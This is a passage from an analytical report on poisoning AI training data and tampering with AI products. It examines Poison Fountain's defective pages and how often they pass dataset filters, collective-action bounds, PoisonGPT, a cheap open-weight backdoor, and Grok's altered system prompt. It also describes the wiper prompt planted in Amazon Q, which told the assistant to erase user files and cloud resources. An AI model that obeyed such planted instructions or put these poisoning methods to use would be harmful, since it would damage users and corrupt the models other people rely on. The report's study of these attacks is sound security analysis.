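Zhang and colleagues then examined Poison Fountain's output. Three researchers checked 322 documents by hand and found at least one defect in 219 of them, or 68.0%. The rate was similar for prose (69.6%) and code (66.5%). The most common problem was broken logic. The researchers found no defects in the other third of the documents, so a model trained on those might even benefit.

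The filters for code removed hardly any of this. Poison Fountain's code passed a public pipeline about as often as ordinary code, and 65.2% of the audited code that passed was defective, almost the same as before filtering. However, that pipeline takes its code from public repositories, so the test shows what would happen if somebody uploaded the code to one, not what happens when a web crawler collects it.

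Prose had a harder time. The researchers ran it through three public text pipelines, together with ordinary material and the output of the two crawler traps:

| Material | Passed FineWeb's filters | Passed C4's filters | Passed DCLM's filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
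| Nepenthes | 5.6–6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

If all the ordinary web pages that passed the filters were in English, Poison Fountain's prose passed FineWeb's filters less often than ordinary English pages did, and C4's about as often. On that assumption, about 31% of the English pages passed FineWeb's filters and 54% passed C4's. The poisoned prose seems to do better than ordinary pages under two of the pipelines when pages in every language are counted, but only 28.1% of those pages were in English, and the pipelines select English text. The filters remove much of the poisoned prose, but they also remove much of the ordinary text.

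The low figures do not apply to every crawler trap. Pages from one built by a blogger passed FineWeb's filters 69.1% of the time and C4's 63.6% of the time.

### Fourteen pages

Faulty documents cannot affect a model unless a crawler collects them. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl's archives from January to June 2026 for the output of tools whose addresses people had posted on Reddit. They found 564 distinct documents, of which 495 came from Nepenthes, 55 from the blogger's trap and only 14 from Poison Fountain. Ten of those 14 were code and four were prose.

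All 564 came from sites that the tools' own developers run. The researchers also checked one independent website that served Poison Fountain's material, and Common Crawl had no record of it. These findings provide little evidence that outside participation had achieved much by June.

The true number is probably higher than 14. A website owner can join the campaign without announcing it, and researchers cannot search the archive for copies of known samples because the service generates something new for every request. AI companies also run their own crawlers and do not publish what these collect. The figure of 250 documents is not a threshold for Poison Fountain's success, because those documents all planted the same backdoor and Poison Fountain's pages do not.

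FineWeb, the published training dataset, contains crawls only up to June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so it could not include the campaign's material. It could, however, contain output from Nepenthes. When the researchers ran archived Nepenthes pages through their copy of FineWeb's filters, 3.0% passed. The two crawls they scanned had captured 36 Nepenthes pages, so about one should have reached FineWeb (36 × 0.03 ≈ 1.1), and they found exactly one. This suggests that their copy works like the original, although one page is weak evidence.

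### The missing measurement

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of harm from Poison Fountain to any model. Zhang and colleagues tested only public pipelines and did not train a model on Poison Fountain's output. They showed that some of the material can reach an archive and pass filters, which is necessary but not sufficient to harm a model.

Researchers could directly test whether Poison Fountain degrades models by training two otherwise identical small models, one with its documents and one without, and comparing them on programming and factual questions. Graf and colleagues did much the same for brand preferences. Only the company behind a leading commercial model could run this test on it, because outsiders have no clean copy to compare. A faulty program from a chatbot does not by itself prove that the poisoning worked, since chatbots wrote faulty programs before Poison Fountain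 began.

The campaign could also harm people it does not target. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of damage to systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies, which it says often have narrower datasets and fewer security checks than the big chatbots. It gives no example of such damage. A model trained only on a hospital's own records would not take in Poison Fountain's pages, but one built on a general model might inherit whatever that model had learned from them.

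Small developers and university researchers seem more exposed. Many train on public datasets and rely on the kind of filters that let most of the faulty code through, while the largest companies can afford to build better ones.

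## How large a coordinated group must be

Nobody knows how many website owners would have to join Poison Fountain before a commercial model got worse. A mathematical theory gives an answer for simpler systems, which sort people or their data into fixed categories. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues studied what happens when some of a company's users agree to change their data in the same way, so that the model trained on it serves them better. They had gig workers in mind, not hacktivists, and call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", although their main strategy technically plants a backdoor.

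The theory shows that a very small group can succeed if its signal, the change its members make to their data, is rare in everyone else's data.

### The bound

Suppose a freelancing website uses a model to label résumés with skills, and some freelancers want the label "software developer". They all add an unusual mark to their résumés and list that skill. If the model learns to connect the mark with the label, anyone who adds the mark later will get the label.

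The theory describes this with six quantities:

- α is the group's share of the training data.
- *S*(α) is the group's success, meaning the chance that the model gives the chosen label to a randomly picked person's résumé once the mark is on it.
- ξ is the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the mark, or an upper limit on that share.
- Δ is the gap between the chosen label and its strongest rival among ordinary résumés with the mark, for the kind of résumé where the gap is widest. It is 0 if the chosen label is always at least as likely as any other, and 1 if some kind of résumé always has a different label.
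- ε measures how far the model is from fitting its training data perfectly. It is 0 for a perfect fit and must be below 0.5.
- *S*\* is the level of success the group is aiming for.

In the revised version of August 2024, Hardt and colleagues prove that

*S*(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α) ÷ α] × [((1 − ε)Δ + ε) ÷ (1 − 2ε)] × ξ

The proof assumes that the members are a random sample of the users, that they can change both their résumés and the labels, and that the company trains on whatever it receives without trying to remove the mark. It also assumes unlimited data, so it ignores random sampling error.

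With a perfectly fitted model (ε = 0) and the worst possible gap (Δ = 1), the middle bracket equals 1 and the formula shrinks to the version in *Performative Prediction* (2023):

*S*(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α) ÷ α] × ξ

The last term is the number of ordinary résumés with the mark divided by the number of résumés from the group. Suppose a website has a million résumés and the group supplies 1% of them, or 10,000. The mark could be an odd symbol that appears in 0.01% of ordinary résumés, or a stock phrase such as "team player" that appears in, say, 1%.

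| Signal | Ordinary résumés with it | Guaranteed success of a 1% group | Group size that guarantees 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd symbol (0.01%) | 99 | 1 − 99 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 99% | 0.1% |
| Stock phrase (1%) | 9,900 | 1 − 9,900 ÷ 10,000 = 1% | 9.1% |

The last column comes from solving the short formula for α, which gives ξ ÷ (1 − *S*\* + ξ).

The 1% guarantee describes the worst case, and a real group would probably do better. If the model used only the presence of the phrase, the group would succeed every time, because its 10,000 résumés would outnumber the other 9,900. But the model also uses the rest of the résumé, and in the worst case the ordinary résumés could cancel out the group's for 99% of the people on the site.

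A poorly fitted model weakens the guarantee, but only slightly when the signal is rare. With ε at 0.4, the guarantee for the odd symbol falls from 99% to 95%.

### Résumés with a dash

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 real résumés from a freelancing platform. They used 25,000 to train a small language model to recognise ten computing skills, and kept the rest for testing. The signal was a small dash, not otherwise used in the résumés, inserted after every 20th word. Over more than 2,000 training runs, they varied how many of the 25,000 résumés contained the dash, then added it to all the test résumés to see whether the model assigned the chosen skill.

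When the group could change both text and labels, it consistently controlled the model with well under 0.5% of the training data, which is fewer than 125 résumés. (The paper's introduction says fewer than 100.)

Workers often can't choose their own labels, so the researchers also tested a version in which only people who already had the skill took part, changing only the text of their résumés. To get the skill onto the model's list, the group had to change about 10% of the résumés with that skill, or between 1% and 5% of the whole dataset, depending on how common the skill was. This did not reliably make the skill the model's first choice.

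The number of words between dashes hardly mattered, as one would expect if rarity is what matters. Longer training helped the group, because a model that fits its data more closely also learns the planted connection better. When the researchers randomly scrambled some of the other labels, the text-only group did much better, because the ordinary data then gave weaker evidence for a different answer.

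### Fans and playlists

A group does not always have to plant anything false. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated fans who each add one song by a little-known artist to a playlist they already own. They retrained a recommendation model that the streaming service Deezer had used for all its customers, on a public set of one million Spotify playlists. They then measured

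amplification = (share of test playlists for which the model recommends the song) ÷ (share of training playlists that the fans changed)

An amplification of 1 means that the song gets recommendations in proportion to the fans' numbers. The result depended enormously on where in the playlist the fans put it:

| Where the fans put the song | 0.02% of playlists | 0.1% of playlists | 0.2% of playlists |
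|---|---|---|---|
| The same early position in every playlist | 0 | 0–0.02 | 0–0.07 |
| A random position | 0 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Directly after a rarely used song | 22.8 | 16.4 | 10.7 |

The third method works for the same reason as the odd symbol. Few other playlists contain a given rare song, so one example can be enough to determine what the model predicts after it.

Amplification peaked at about 25, which was 40 times that of an average song with as many appearances in the data. The paper is inconsistent about how many fans this took, giving 60 playlists in its introduction and 0.025% of the data, or about 250 playlists, in its results section. Both numbers are small, but the model also recommended the song for only roughly 0.6% of playlists (25 times 0.025%).

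The fans also need to know which songs are rare, and the streaming service does not publish this. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner estimated rarity from public stream counts. Using these estimates, a group with 1% of the playlists achieved more than 85% of the effect it would have had with full information. A group with 0.1% of the playlists achieved about half of its full-information effect.

The new song's success did little harm to other listeners and did not hurt any particular artist. However, the researchers acknowledge that a star's fans could use the same method and make the charts even more unequal. They did not test the method on a live service, and they found no sign in their data, from 2010 to 2017, that anyone had used it.

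### Who would join?

A group also has to recruit its members, and people who stay out may benefit anyway. Hardt and colleagues adapt a standard model from economics. Joining costs each person *c*, the group's success is worth *S*(α) to a member, and someone who stays out still gets a fraction γ of that. A self-interested person joins only if

*S*(α) > *c* ÷ (1 − γ)

If *c* is 0.05 and outsiders get 90% of the benefit, people will join once the group succeeds more than half the time. If outsiders get 96%, the required success rate is 125%, which is impossible, so nobody joins. The freelancers have this problem because anyone who hears about the mark can use it without helping to plant it.

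Hacktivists would seem to be even worse off, because everybody who dislikes a company can enjoy its embarrassment, so γ is close to 1. Yet r/poisonAI has tens of thousands of subscribers, probably because writing about rabid politicians is fun and takes almost no effort.

Members may also want to know beforehand whether the plan will work, especially if changing their data could get them into trouble. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) points out that the original formula depends on quantities a group cannot see, such as how common its signal is among everyone else. It shows how members can pool their data to estimate these quantities and calculate a guarantee in advance. A group of 10,000 can estimate them better than a group of 100, even if both make up 1% of users, so Gauthier and colleagues suggest that larger platforms may be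 more vulnerable.

### Correcting unfair treatment

Some recent work uses the theory to make a model fairer. In *Fairness for the People, by the People*, Ben-Dov, Samadi and colleagues (2025) note that a company may have no incentive to fix a biased model, since the usual remedies tend to make it somewhat less accurate. They ask what a minority could do if the company trains on data its users supply.

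Their answer builds on another strategy from the 2023 paper, called erasing a signal, which teaches a model to ignore a piece of information. Members of the minority replace the labels on their own data with estimates of the labels they would have had in the majority. A model trained on the changed data is less likely to treat the two groups differently. In an example on Ben-Dov and colleagues' poster, the measure of unfairness falls from 0.13 to 0.03 while the model's error stays at 0.15. They tested three ways of choosing the new labels on five real datasets.

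This works only where people control their own labels. A freelancer can list a different skill, but a borrower cannot change the bank's record of a missed payment.

Data poisoning also works only if the company retrains its model. *Test-Time Collective Action* (Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager, 2026) therefore presents a method for a model that stays fixed. In its example, a photo-sharing site's software mislabels some users' pictures more often than others', so fewer people find them. Members of the group pool the site's answers to many test pictures and use them to build an imitation of its model. They then use the imitation to work out a slight alteration for each kind of picture that makes the real model more likely to recognise it, which is roughly the reverse of Glaze, a tool that alters artworks so that models misread their style.

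In tests on standard image collections, including one of faces, fairly small groups closed most of the gap in accuracy. Users working alone needed roughly 105 to 308 times as many queries in total for a similar result. But group members have to know a picture's correct label to choose the right alteration, and the same technique could just as easily push a model towards a wrong label.

This method is not data poisoning because it does not change the model or its training data. It affects only the pictures that members alter, while successful relabelling could also help people who had never heard of the campaign.

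### Why chatbots are different

The formula can't be applied directly to the number of activists trying to change a chatbot. It assumes that each person supplies one piece of data, but on the web one person with a text generator can publish thousands of pages, so the "group" might be a single developer. The group's influence depends on the share of the training data that its pages make up after crawling and filtering, which outsiders cannot measure. Removing duplicates may also reduce a coordinated group's influence especially sharply if its members all post the same text.

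The assumption of unlimited data also fails. If a signal never occurs in ordinary data, ξ is 0 and the formula predicts complete success for a group of any size, even one that contributes a single document. A real model needs enough examples of the signal to learn it, which is why 100 documents were too few in the backdoor experiment.

The theory also assumes that the company does not respond. A campaign that recruits in public reveals its signal, and the company can then delete every page that contains it. Bhange and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a company can also train on data it collected before the campaign began, or wait for a model that resists the method. The training method can also change how large a group must be, which is the subject of *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* (2024). *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) considers companies that train with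 differential privacy, which ought to make small groups weaker because it adds noise so that no one person's data has much influence.

Chatbots are also trained in several rounds on different data, and *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* warns that results about groups acting on one shared dataset do not directly apply to this kind of training.

The biggest problem for a protest is that poisoning takes little effort only when the signal is rare. The freelancers can type their own signal whenever they need it, but a hacktivist usually wants ordinary people to see the bad answer, and they ask about subjects that many pages already cover. An invented subject partly avoids this problem, because publicity can make people ask about it. Retrieval poisoning doesn't have these limits.

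### Groups that pull in different directions

Political campaigns have opponents, who can plant data too. Suppose that the 1% group on the freelancing website uses the odd symbol, and a second group, with 0.5% of the résumés, adds the same symbol but lists a different skill. The first group's 10,000 résumés now compete with 5,000 from its opponents and about 98 ordinary ones. Its guarantee falls from 99% to 49%:

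1 − 5,098 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.49

If the second group is as large as the first, neither has any guarantee. But two groups that use different rare symbols barely affect each other in this calculation, so a group is safest from its opponents while they don't know its signal.

*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) develops the first general theory of collective action by more than one group, and finds that the outcome depends on the groups' sizes and how well their aims agree. An opposing group may have no preferred label of its own and only want to break the connection that the first group planted, which Gauthier and colleagues call unplanting. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) covers many groups that plant and unplant signals at the same time, and measures success for each group and for all of them together.

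## Tampering with released software and models

Someone who can alter released software or a released model doesn't have to wait for a company to collect planted data, or recruit the large group that some data poisoning needs to have any effect. The difficulty is getting access, which can be a crime without permission.

### Amazon's coding assistant

Amazon Q Developer is an AI assistant that helps programmers write code. Many use it through an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. The extension's source code is public, and outsiders can propose changes to it.

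In July 2025 somebody added an instruction to the Amazon Q extension for VS Code, telling the assistant to wipe the user's computer and the files and other resources that the user kept in Amazon's cloud. Amazon sent the instruction out to customers on July 17 in version 1.84.0. The person who claimed responsibility told 404 Media that they had proposed a change on July 13 and received "admin credentials on a silver platter", according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025).

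*Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), published by Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, confirms most of this. The system that turns the source code into a finished product had a credential with too many permissions. The intruder used it to add the code, and the next release automatically included that code.

The instruction never reached the assistant because the code that should have delivered it contained a syntax error. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, explains that the code ran when a user opened the extension, but its call to the assistant failed. The entry rates the problem as medium (5.1 out of 10). AWS told SC Media that no customer's resources had been affected.

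The number of people at risk is not publicly known. SC Media reports more than 964,000 installations, but that is the total since the extension first appeared, not the number of people who had version 1.84.0.

### A test of Amazon's honesty

The intruder said the aim was to expose Amazon's "'AI' security theater". They also said they had deliberately made the instruction defective, as a warning and to see whether Amazon would "publicly own up to their bad security". This motive fits hacktivism, since the intruder was criticizing the people who run an AI system in a way that was bound to attract attention. The method fits data poisoning less well, because the intruder tried to change what the assistant would read by altering Amazon's own product rather than a web page.

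The syntax error is consistent with the intruder's story, but also with a vandal making a mistake and inventing the story later. According to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the intruder said they could have done much more damage with their access. This is probably true, and it slightly supports the story.

Amazon did poorly on the test. On the evening of July 23, six days after the release and hours after 404 Media published its article, AWS announced that somebody had "attempted" a potentially unapproved change. In its bulletin, as updated two days later, AWS acknowledges that the malicious code had gone out with the extension. The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* points out that an earlier notice would have let customers check their computers at once. A former AWS manager told the publication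 that the silence was arguably worse than the code. How much worse depends on when Amazon learned of the change, a date its bulletins do not give.

The stunt exposed a weakness in Amazon's software release process that had little to do with AI. With the same access, the intruder could have added ordinary destructive code that would run without the assistant. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, told SC Media that coding agents run with special privileges on a laptop whose owner is "not in control". Those privileges are a good reason to worry about what a planted instruction might do, but they do not explain how the intruder was able to plant this one.

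### Researchers who told Amazon

The incident led researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, to look for similar weaknesses in Amazon's other public projects. Wiz's *CodeBreach* describes how, in August 2025, they gained full control of one of these projects, a set of tools for JavaScript programmers. Wiz estimates that 66% of cloud environments contain these tools, so an attacker who controlled the project could have done far more harm than the one who altered Amazon Q.

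The researchers stopped at that point and reported the problem on August 25. Amazon met with them the same day and fixed the main flaw within 48 hours. Wiz published its findings nearly five months later, on January 15, 2026. In this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes.

Neither company's account mentions Amazon giving the researchers permission before they got in. In that respect the researchers resembled the intruder, but they added no harmful code and told Amazon promptly. In *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026), AWS thanks them for their "responsible collaboration".

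Wiz also found a gap in the protection that Amazon had introduced after the attack on Amazon Q. Amazon made a better repair after Wiz reported the gap privately, although Wiz might never have looked without the attack. According to another AWS bulletin (2025), other researchers, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had worked with Amazon through coordinated disclosure on the weakness behind the original attack.

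Wiz warned Amazon privately and still published a detailed account of Amazon's mistake, without any customer having to install a malicious update first. A hacktivist may object that a private warning gives the company time to prepare its excuses. It does make the eventual story less embarrassing, since the company can announce the problem and the repair together.

### Flawed code for Linux

In an earlier experiment, in 2020, the University of Minnesota researchers Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu tested whether deliberate security flaws would get past human reviewers. They sent small repairs, some of which introduced such flaws, to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The researchers said they had taken care to keep the bad code out of Linux itself.

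Anyone can propose a change to Linux, so the researchers did not need to break in. However, they used false names, and the reviewers had not agreed to take part in an experiment. If a flaw had got into Linux, it could have affected a vast number of computers.

In April 2021 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, banned contributions from the university. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. Volunteers then rechecked hundreds of earlier contributions from people at the university, most of which were sound. The researchers could have avoided much of this by warning a few senior developers beforehand, though the test might have been less realistic if word had reached the reviewers.

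### One false fact about the moon

In 2023 the startup Mithril Security altered GPT-J-6B, a free language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. The company uploaded the altered version, PoisonGPT, to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, under a name one letter away from EleutherAI's.

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin explain that they edited the model's parameters directly to replace a single fact. They used no planted text, so this was not data poisoning, but it had much the same result as targeted training poisoning. The model still gave normal answers to other questions.

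Huynh and Hardouin argue that standard tests would miss the change, and they are probably right, because a general test can cover only a tiny fraction of the facts that somebody might alter. They report that the change moved the model's accuracy on one test, ToxiGen, by only 0.1%. That is weak support, because ToxiGen is about toxic language and nobody would expect it to reveal an error about the moon landing.

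People downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). The model's page warned that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not reveal the false fact. Daniel Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, told Vice that the people who downloaded it almost certainly knew about the alteration. If any of them did not, a chatbot built on the model could have misled its users about one easily checked fact.

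Anyone was free to modify GPT-J-6B, but Hugging Face's rules prohibited intentionally deceptive content. Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but did not mention that it would upload the model. Mithril was promoting a product that would certify where a model came from, and Huynh later said that more coordination "could have been useful to properly market our findings". Hugging Face agreed that the problem was real but described Mithril's framing as an advertisement.

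### Ten examples and under $100

Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, demonstrated in July 2026 how to poison an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download and change. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, which cites The Register, reports that ten poisoned training examples were enough to make the model reliably write code with a serious security flaw that could let an attacker run commands on somebody else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

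Ten is far fewer than the 250 documents in the backdoor experiment, but those 250 had to influence a model during pre-training, among billions of words of ordinary text. Paxton-Fear fine-tuned a finished model and could choose everything in the additional training data, which a protester who posts pages on the web cannot do.

The owner of a copy can alter the model without breaking into anything, and Digital Trends does not report that Paxton-Fear released the altered version. Nobody else was at risk unless it got out. Warning the model's maker in advance also matters less here, because the maker had no specific mistake to fix. People want open weights partly so that they can retrain the model.

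Somebody could download an altered copy of released software or a model and trust it. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from the security company where Paxton-Fear also works, finds no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. But it argues that nobody can reliably detect such tampering, which makes the lack of evidence less reassuring. Detection may improve, since Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes properties of backdoors that could be used to build a practical scanner for open-weight models.

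### Who changed Grok's instructions?

On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they asked. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes one user who wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary and got a discussion of attacks on white farmers. The replies stopped within a few hours, and somebody deleted many of them.

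More than a day later, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot. Changing these instructions doesn't alter the model's parameters but can affect every conversation at once. xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

xAI said that somebody had circumvented its review process, and promised checks to stop employees from changing Grok's instructions without review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). This suggests that xAI suspected an insider, but the company did not name anyone or give a motive. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide* called the person's identity "a real mystery".

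An employee who believed the claim might have wanted Grok to spread it. An employee angry with xAI might have wanted to make the chatbot look ridiculous, which would make the change an insider protest. The change could also have been a clumsy attempt to adjust Grok's answers on one subject, by someone who did not intend it to bring up South Africa in a conversation about baseball. The replies are consistent with all three explanations. There is also no independent evidence that the change was unauthorised, a description that suits the company.

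A similar episode occurred that February, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). After the May incident, xAI promised round-the-clock monitoring and published Grok's instructions. The instructions are now on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

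A worse episode followed in July 2025 despite these measures. Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler" after another change to its instructions, apparently made by xAI itself. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, says that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts". A company can therefore accidentally cause its model to give the kind of answer a saboteur would want.

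### What the victim can see

| Case | Who had given permission | Who could have been hurt | Was the maker told first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Nobody | Users of version 1.84.0 | No known warning |
| Wiz and Amazon | Apparently nobody | Amazon's customers, if the researchers had gone further | Yes, before publication |
| Linux | Anyone may propose changes, but the reviewers had not agreed to a test | Linux users, if a flaw had got through | No |
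| PoisonGPT | The model was free to modify, but Hugging Face banned deceptive uploads | Users of a chatbot built on it | No |
| Paxton-Fear's model | Anyone may alter their own copy | Nobody, unless it was released | No specific flaw to report |
| Grok | Nobody, according to xAI | Users of X, who saw the claims | Unknown |

A company that discovers a change in its product can examine the altered code, the credential used and the time of the change, but these don't reveal what the person wanted. Business Today's *AI’s Weakest Link* reports that in early 2026 criminals got into the release process of LiteLLM, a tool that many AI products use, and published a version that stole passwords and other secrets. When Amazon found the malicious code in Amazon Q, it could not have known whether it was dealing with similar criminals or with someone making a point.

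The company also has to respond in much the same way whatever the intruder's motive. It must cancel the credential, remove the code, warn its customers and look for anything else the intruder left behind. A message saying the code is harmless does not help much, because a criminal could send the same message to delay the search.

A warning sent before the altered product reaches anyone is better evidence, because it gives the company a chance to prevent the harm, which a saboteur would rarely want. An intruder loses nothing by giving a journalist an explanation after the release, even if it is true. A warning may also get an insider identified and fired, so an employee with an honest grievance may stay as silent as a saboteur.

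Amazon found that a syntax error had kept the code in version 1.84.0 from doing any damage, but it still told customers to remove every copy.

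## Whether a poisoned answer proves bias

Suppose two parties, Harbour and Hill, are competing to run a small town. A Harbour supporter publishes a false page saying the Harbour candidate for mayor keeps a crocodile, and an AI search tool repeats the story. The supporter then posts a screenshot as proof that the tool is biased against Harbour. The screenshot doesn't prove this, because the supporter wrote the hostile claim and nobody has checked whether the tool would repeat the same story about Hill's candidate.

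### From one answer to a biased system

The supporter's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. After the page went up, the tool gave an answer that was biased against Harbour.
2. A fair tool would not have given that answer.
3. Therefore the tool is biased.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the second is false if "fair" means treating the two parties alike. A tool that repeats any story it finds about any politician is unreliable, but it treats both parties the same. The supporter could replace "fair" with "good", since a good search tool would have checked the story. The premise would then be true, but the argument would show only that the tool isn't good.

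The first premise also has a problem. The answer is false and damages the candidate, but a single answer can't establish bias, which is a systematic difference in treatment.

It can still be weak evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives

odds of bias afterwards = odds beforehand × P(answer, if biased) ÷ P(answer, if fair)

Suppose a fair tool would repeat the planted story in 40% of tries, and a tool biased against Harbour in 60%. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of bias should raise that to 60% after seeing the story in a single try. But if the supporter tried ten times and posted a try that worked, the screenshot is almost worthless as evidence of bias, because ten tries would produce the story at least once 99.4% of the time with a fair tool and 99.99% of the time with a biased one.

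The argument is stronger if the bias was not in the planted text. If the page mentioned only a crocodile and the tool added that Harbour voters are stupid, the insult came from somewhere other than the page. For the same reason, the sentences that Tay repeated on request are weaker evidence about its training than the ones it produced itself. The supporter would still need to have asked the tool the same question before publishing the page, in case it was already insulting Harbour voters or everybody else.

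### Manipulable, careless or unequal

A stunt might show that outsiders can manipulate a system, that its owner was careless, or that it treats groups unequally. Manipulation is the easiest to show. The false answer has to appear only after someone plants the page, and that page has to be its likely source. Germain's invented hot-dog championship showed manipulation well because nobody else had written about it.

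Whether the owner was careless depends on what it knew and how much money and effort a precaution would have taken. The irrelevant ABC News citation in DuckDuckGo's answer about Trump is some evidence of carelessness. It would be stronger evidence if the company had known about similar errors and done nothing.

To prove unequal treatment, the Harbour supporter needs to compare how AI systems treat different groups. Germain and the members of r/poisonAI didn't need that comparison to show that AI systems accept nonsense.

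### When one side is easier to smear

The supporter might reply that the tool repeats false stories about Harbour more readily than false ones about Hill, and that this is itself a bias. This is right in principle. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem in programs that sort images into categories, and calls it robustness bias.

A tiny change to an image can make such a program choose the wrong category, and some images need a smaller change than others. For a group *G* and a change of size τ, the researchers define

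RB(*G*, τ) = | (share of *G* that withstands τ) − (share of everyone else that withstands τ) |

counting only images that the program classified correctly to begin with. In their illustration, a program classifies every item correctly, but a change of a certain size would make it misclassify 70% of one group and 30% of the other. The robustness bias is then |0.3 − 0.7| = 0.4, although a test of ordinary accuracy would give both groups a perfect score. In tests on real images, Nanda and colleagues found less robust groups in almost every case. One model changed its estimate of a Black woman's age after a slight alteration to the photograph, but an equally large alteration did not affect its estimate for a white man.

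But the group that is easier to attack isn't always the one the system otherwise treats worse. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020) tested poisoned data on models that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. When the researchers trained the models to treat groups more equally, the poisoning hurt the majority group significantly more.

*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested language models with loaded questions, which take a false claim for granted (for example, "When did Trump die of rabies?"). The false claims in the test were about German political parties. When OpenAI's GPT model had strong and correct knowledge of the subject, it rejected 56.9% of the false claims about the far-right AfD, the highest rate for any party. The paper calls this a notable political bias. However, the second-highest rate was 51.6%, for the far-left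 Die Linke, so the paper's other suggestion, that GPT rejects falsehoods more effectively when a party's positions are extreme, seems at least as plausible.

### A mirrored test

To test the Harbour supporter's reply, a researcher would need false stories in two versions, one about each party, that differ only in the names. Both versions should appear in the same place among the same other pages. They also have to be equally believable. If Hill once campaigned for a reptile zoo, for example, the crocodile story would be more believable about Hill than about someone else.

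The researcher should ask the same questions before planting anything, to get a baseline, and then many times afterwards in fresh chats. People who mark the answers should not see which party each one is about. The result is the difference between two increases:

gap = (Harbour uptake after − before) − (Hill uptake after − before)

The researcher should also promise in advance to publish the result whatever it shows. If 20 groups test a fair tool, about one will find a "significant" gap by chance at the usual 5% level. If only that group published, the public would be badly misled.

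Suppose the tool never told either story before the planting. Afterwards it repeats the Harbour version in 80 of 200 independent runs (40%) and the Hill version in 44 of 200 (22%), a gap of 18 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance if the researcher repeated the test, is

√(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 200 + 0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about 9 to 27 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

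This calculation depends on the runs being independent. If the researcher used 20 stories with ten runs each, runs about the same story would tend to agree, since some stories are simply more believable. With a correlation of 0.3 between such runs, the 200 runs for each party would be worth only about 54:

200 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 54

The interval would then widen to about 1 to 35 points. Using one story for all 200 runs avoids this problem, but the result might not hold for any other story.

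### What else could cause the gap

A real gap of 18 points might come from the search engine rather than the language model. Suppose the researcher also recorded how often the planted page reached the model:

| Party | Page reached the model | Model repeated the story, if reached | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Hill | 44% | 50% | 22% |

Here the model treats the parties identically, and the search ranking causes the entire gap. Users still get more false stories about Harbour, so the product as a whole treats the parties unequally. But the model itself is not biased against Harbour, and retraining it would not close the gap.

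Existing coverage could produce the same numbers if the local paper has written a lot about Hill's candidate and almost nothing about Harbour's. The researcher could check this by repeating the test in towns where Harbour's candidate is better known.

A high baseline can also limit how much planting increases the rate. If a tool already repeated hostile stories about Hill in 70% of runs, planting could add at most 30 percentage points. A smaller increase for Hill would then be weak evidence that the tool favours Hill.

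### Planting without publishing

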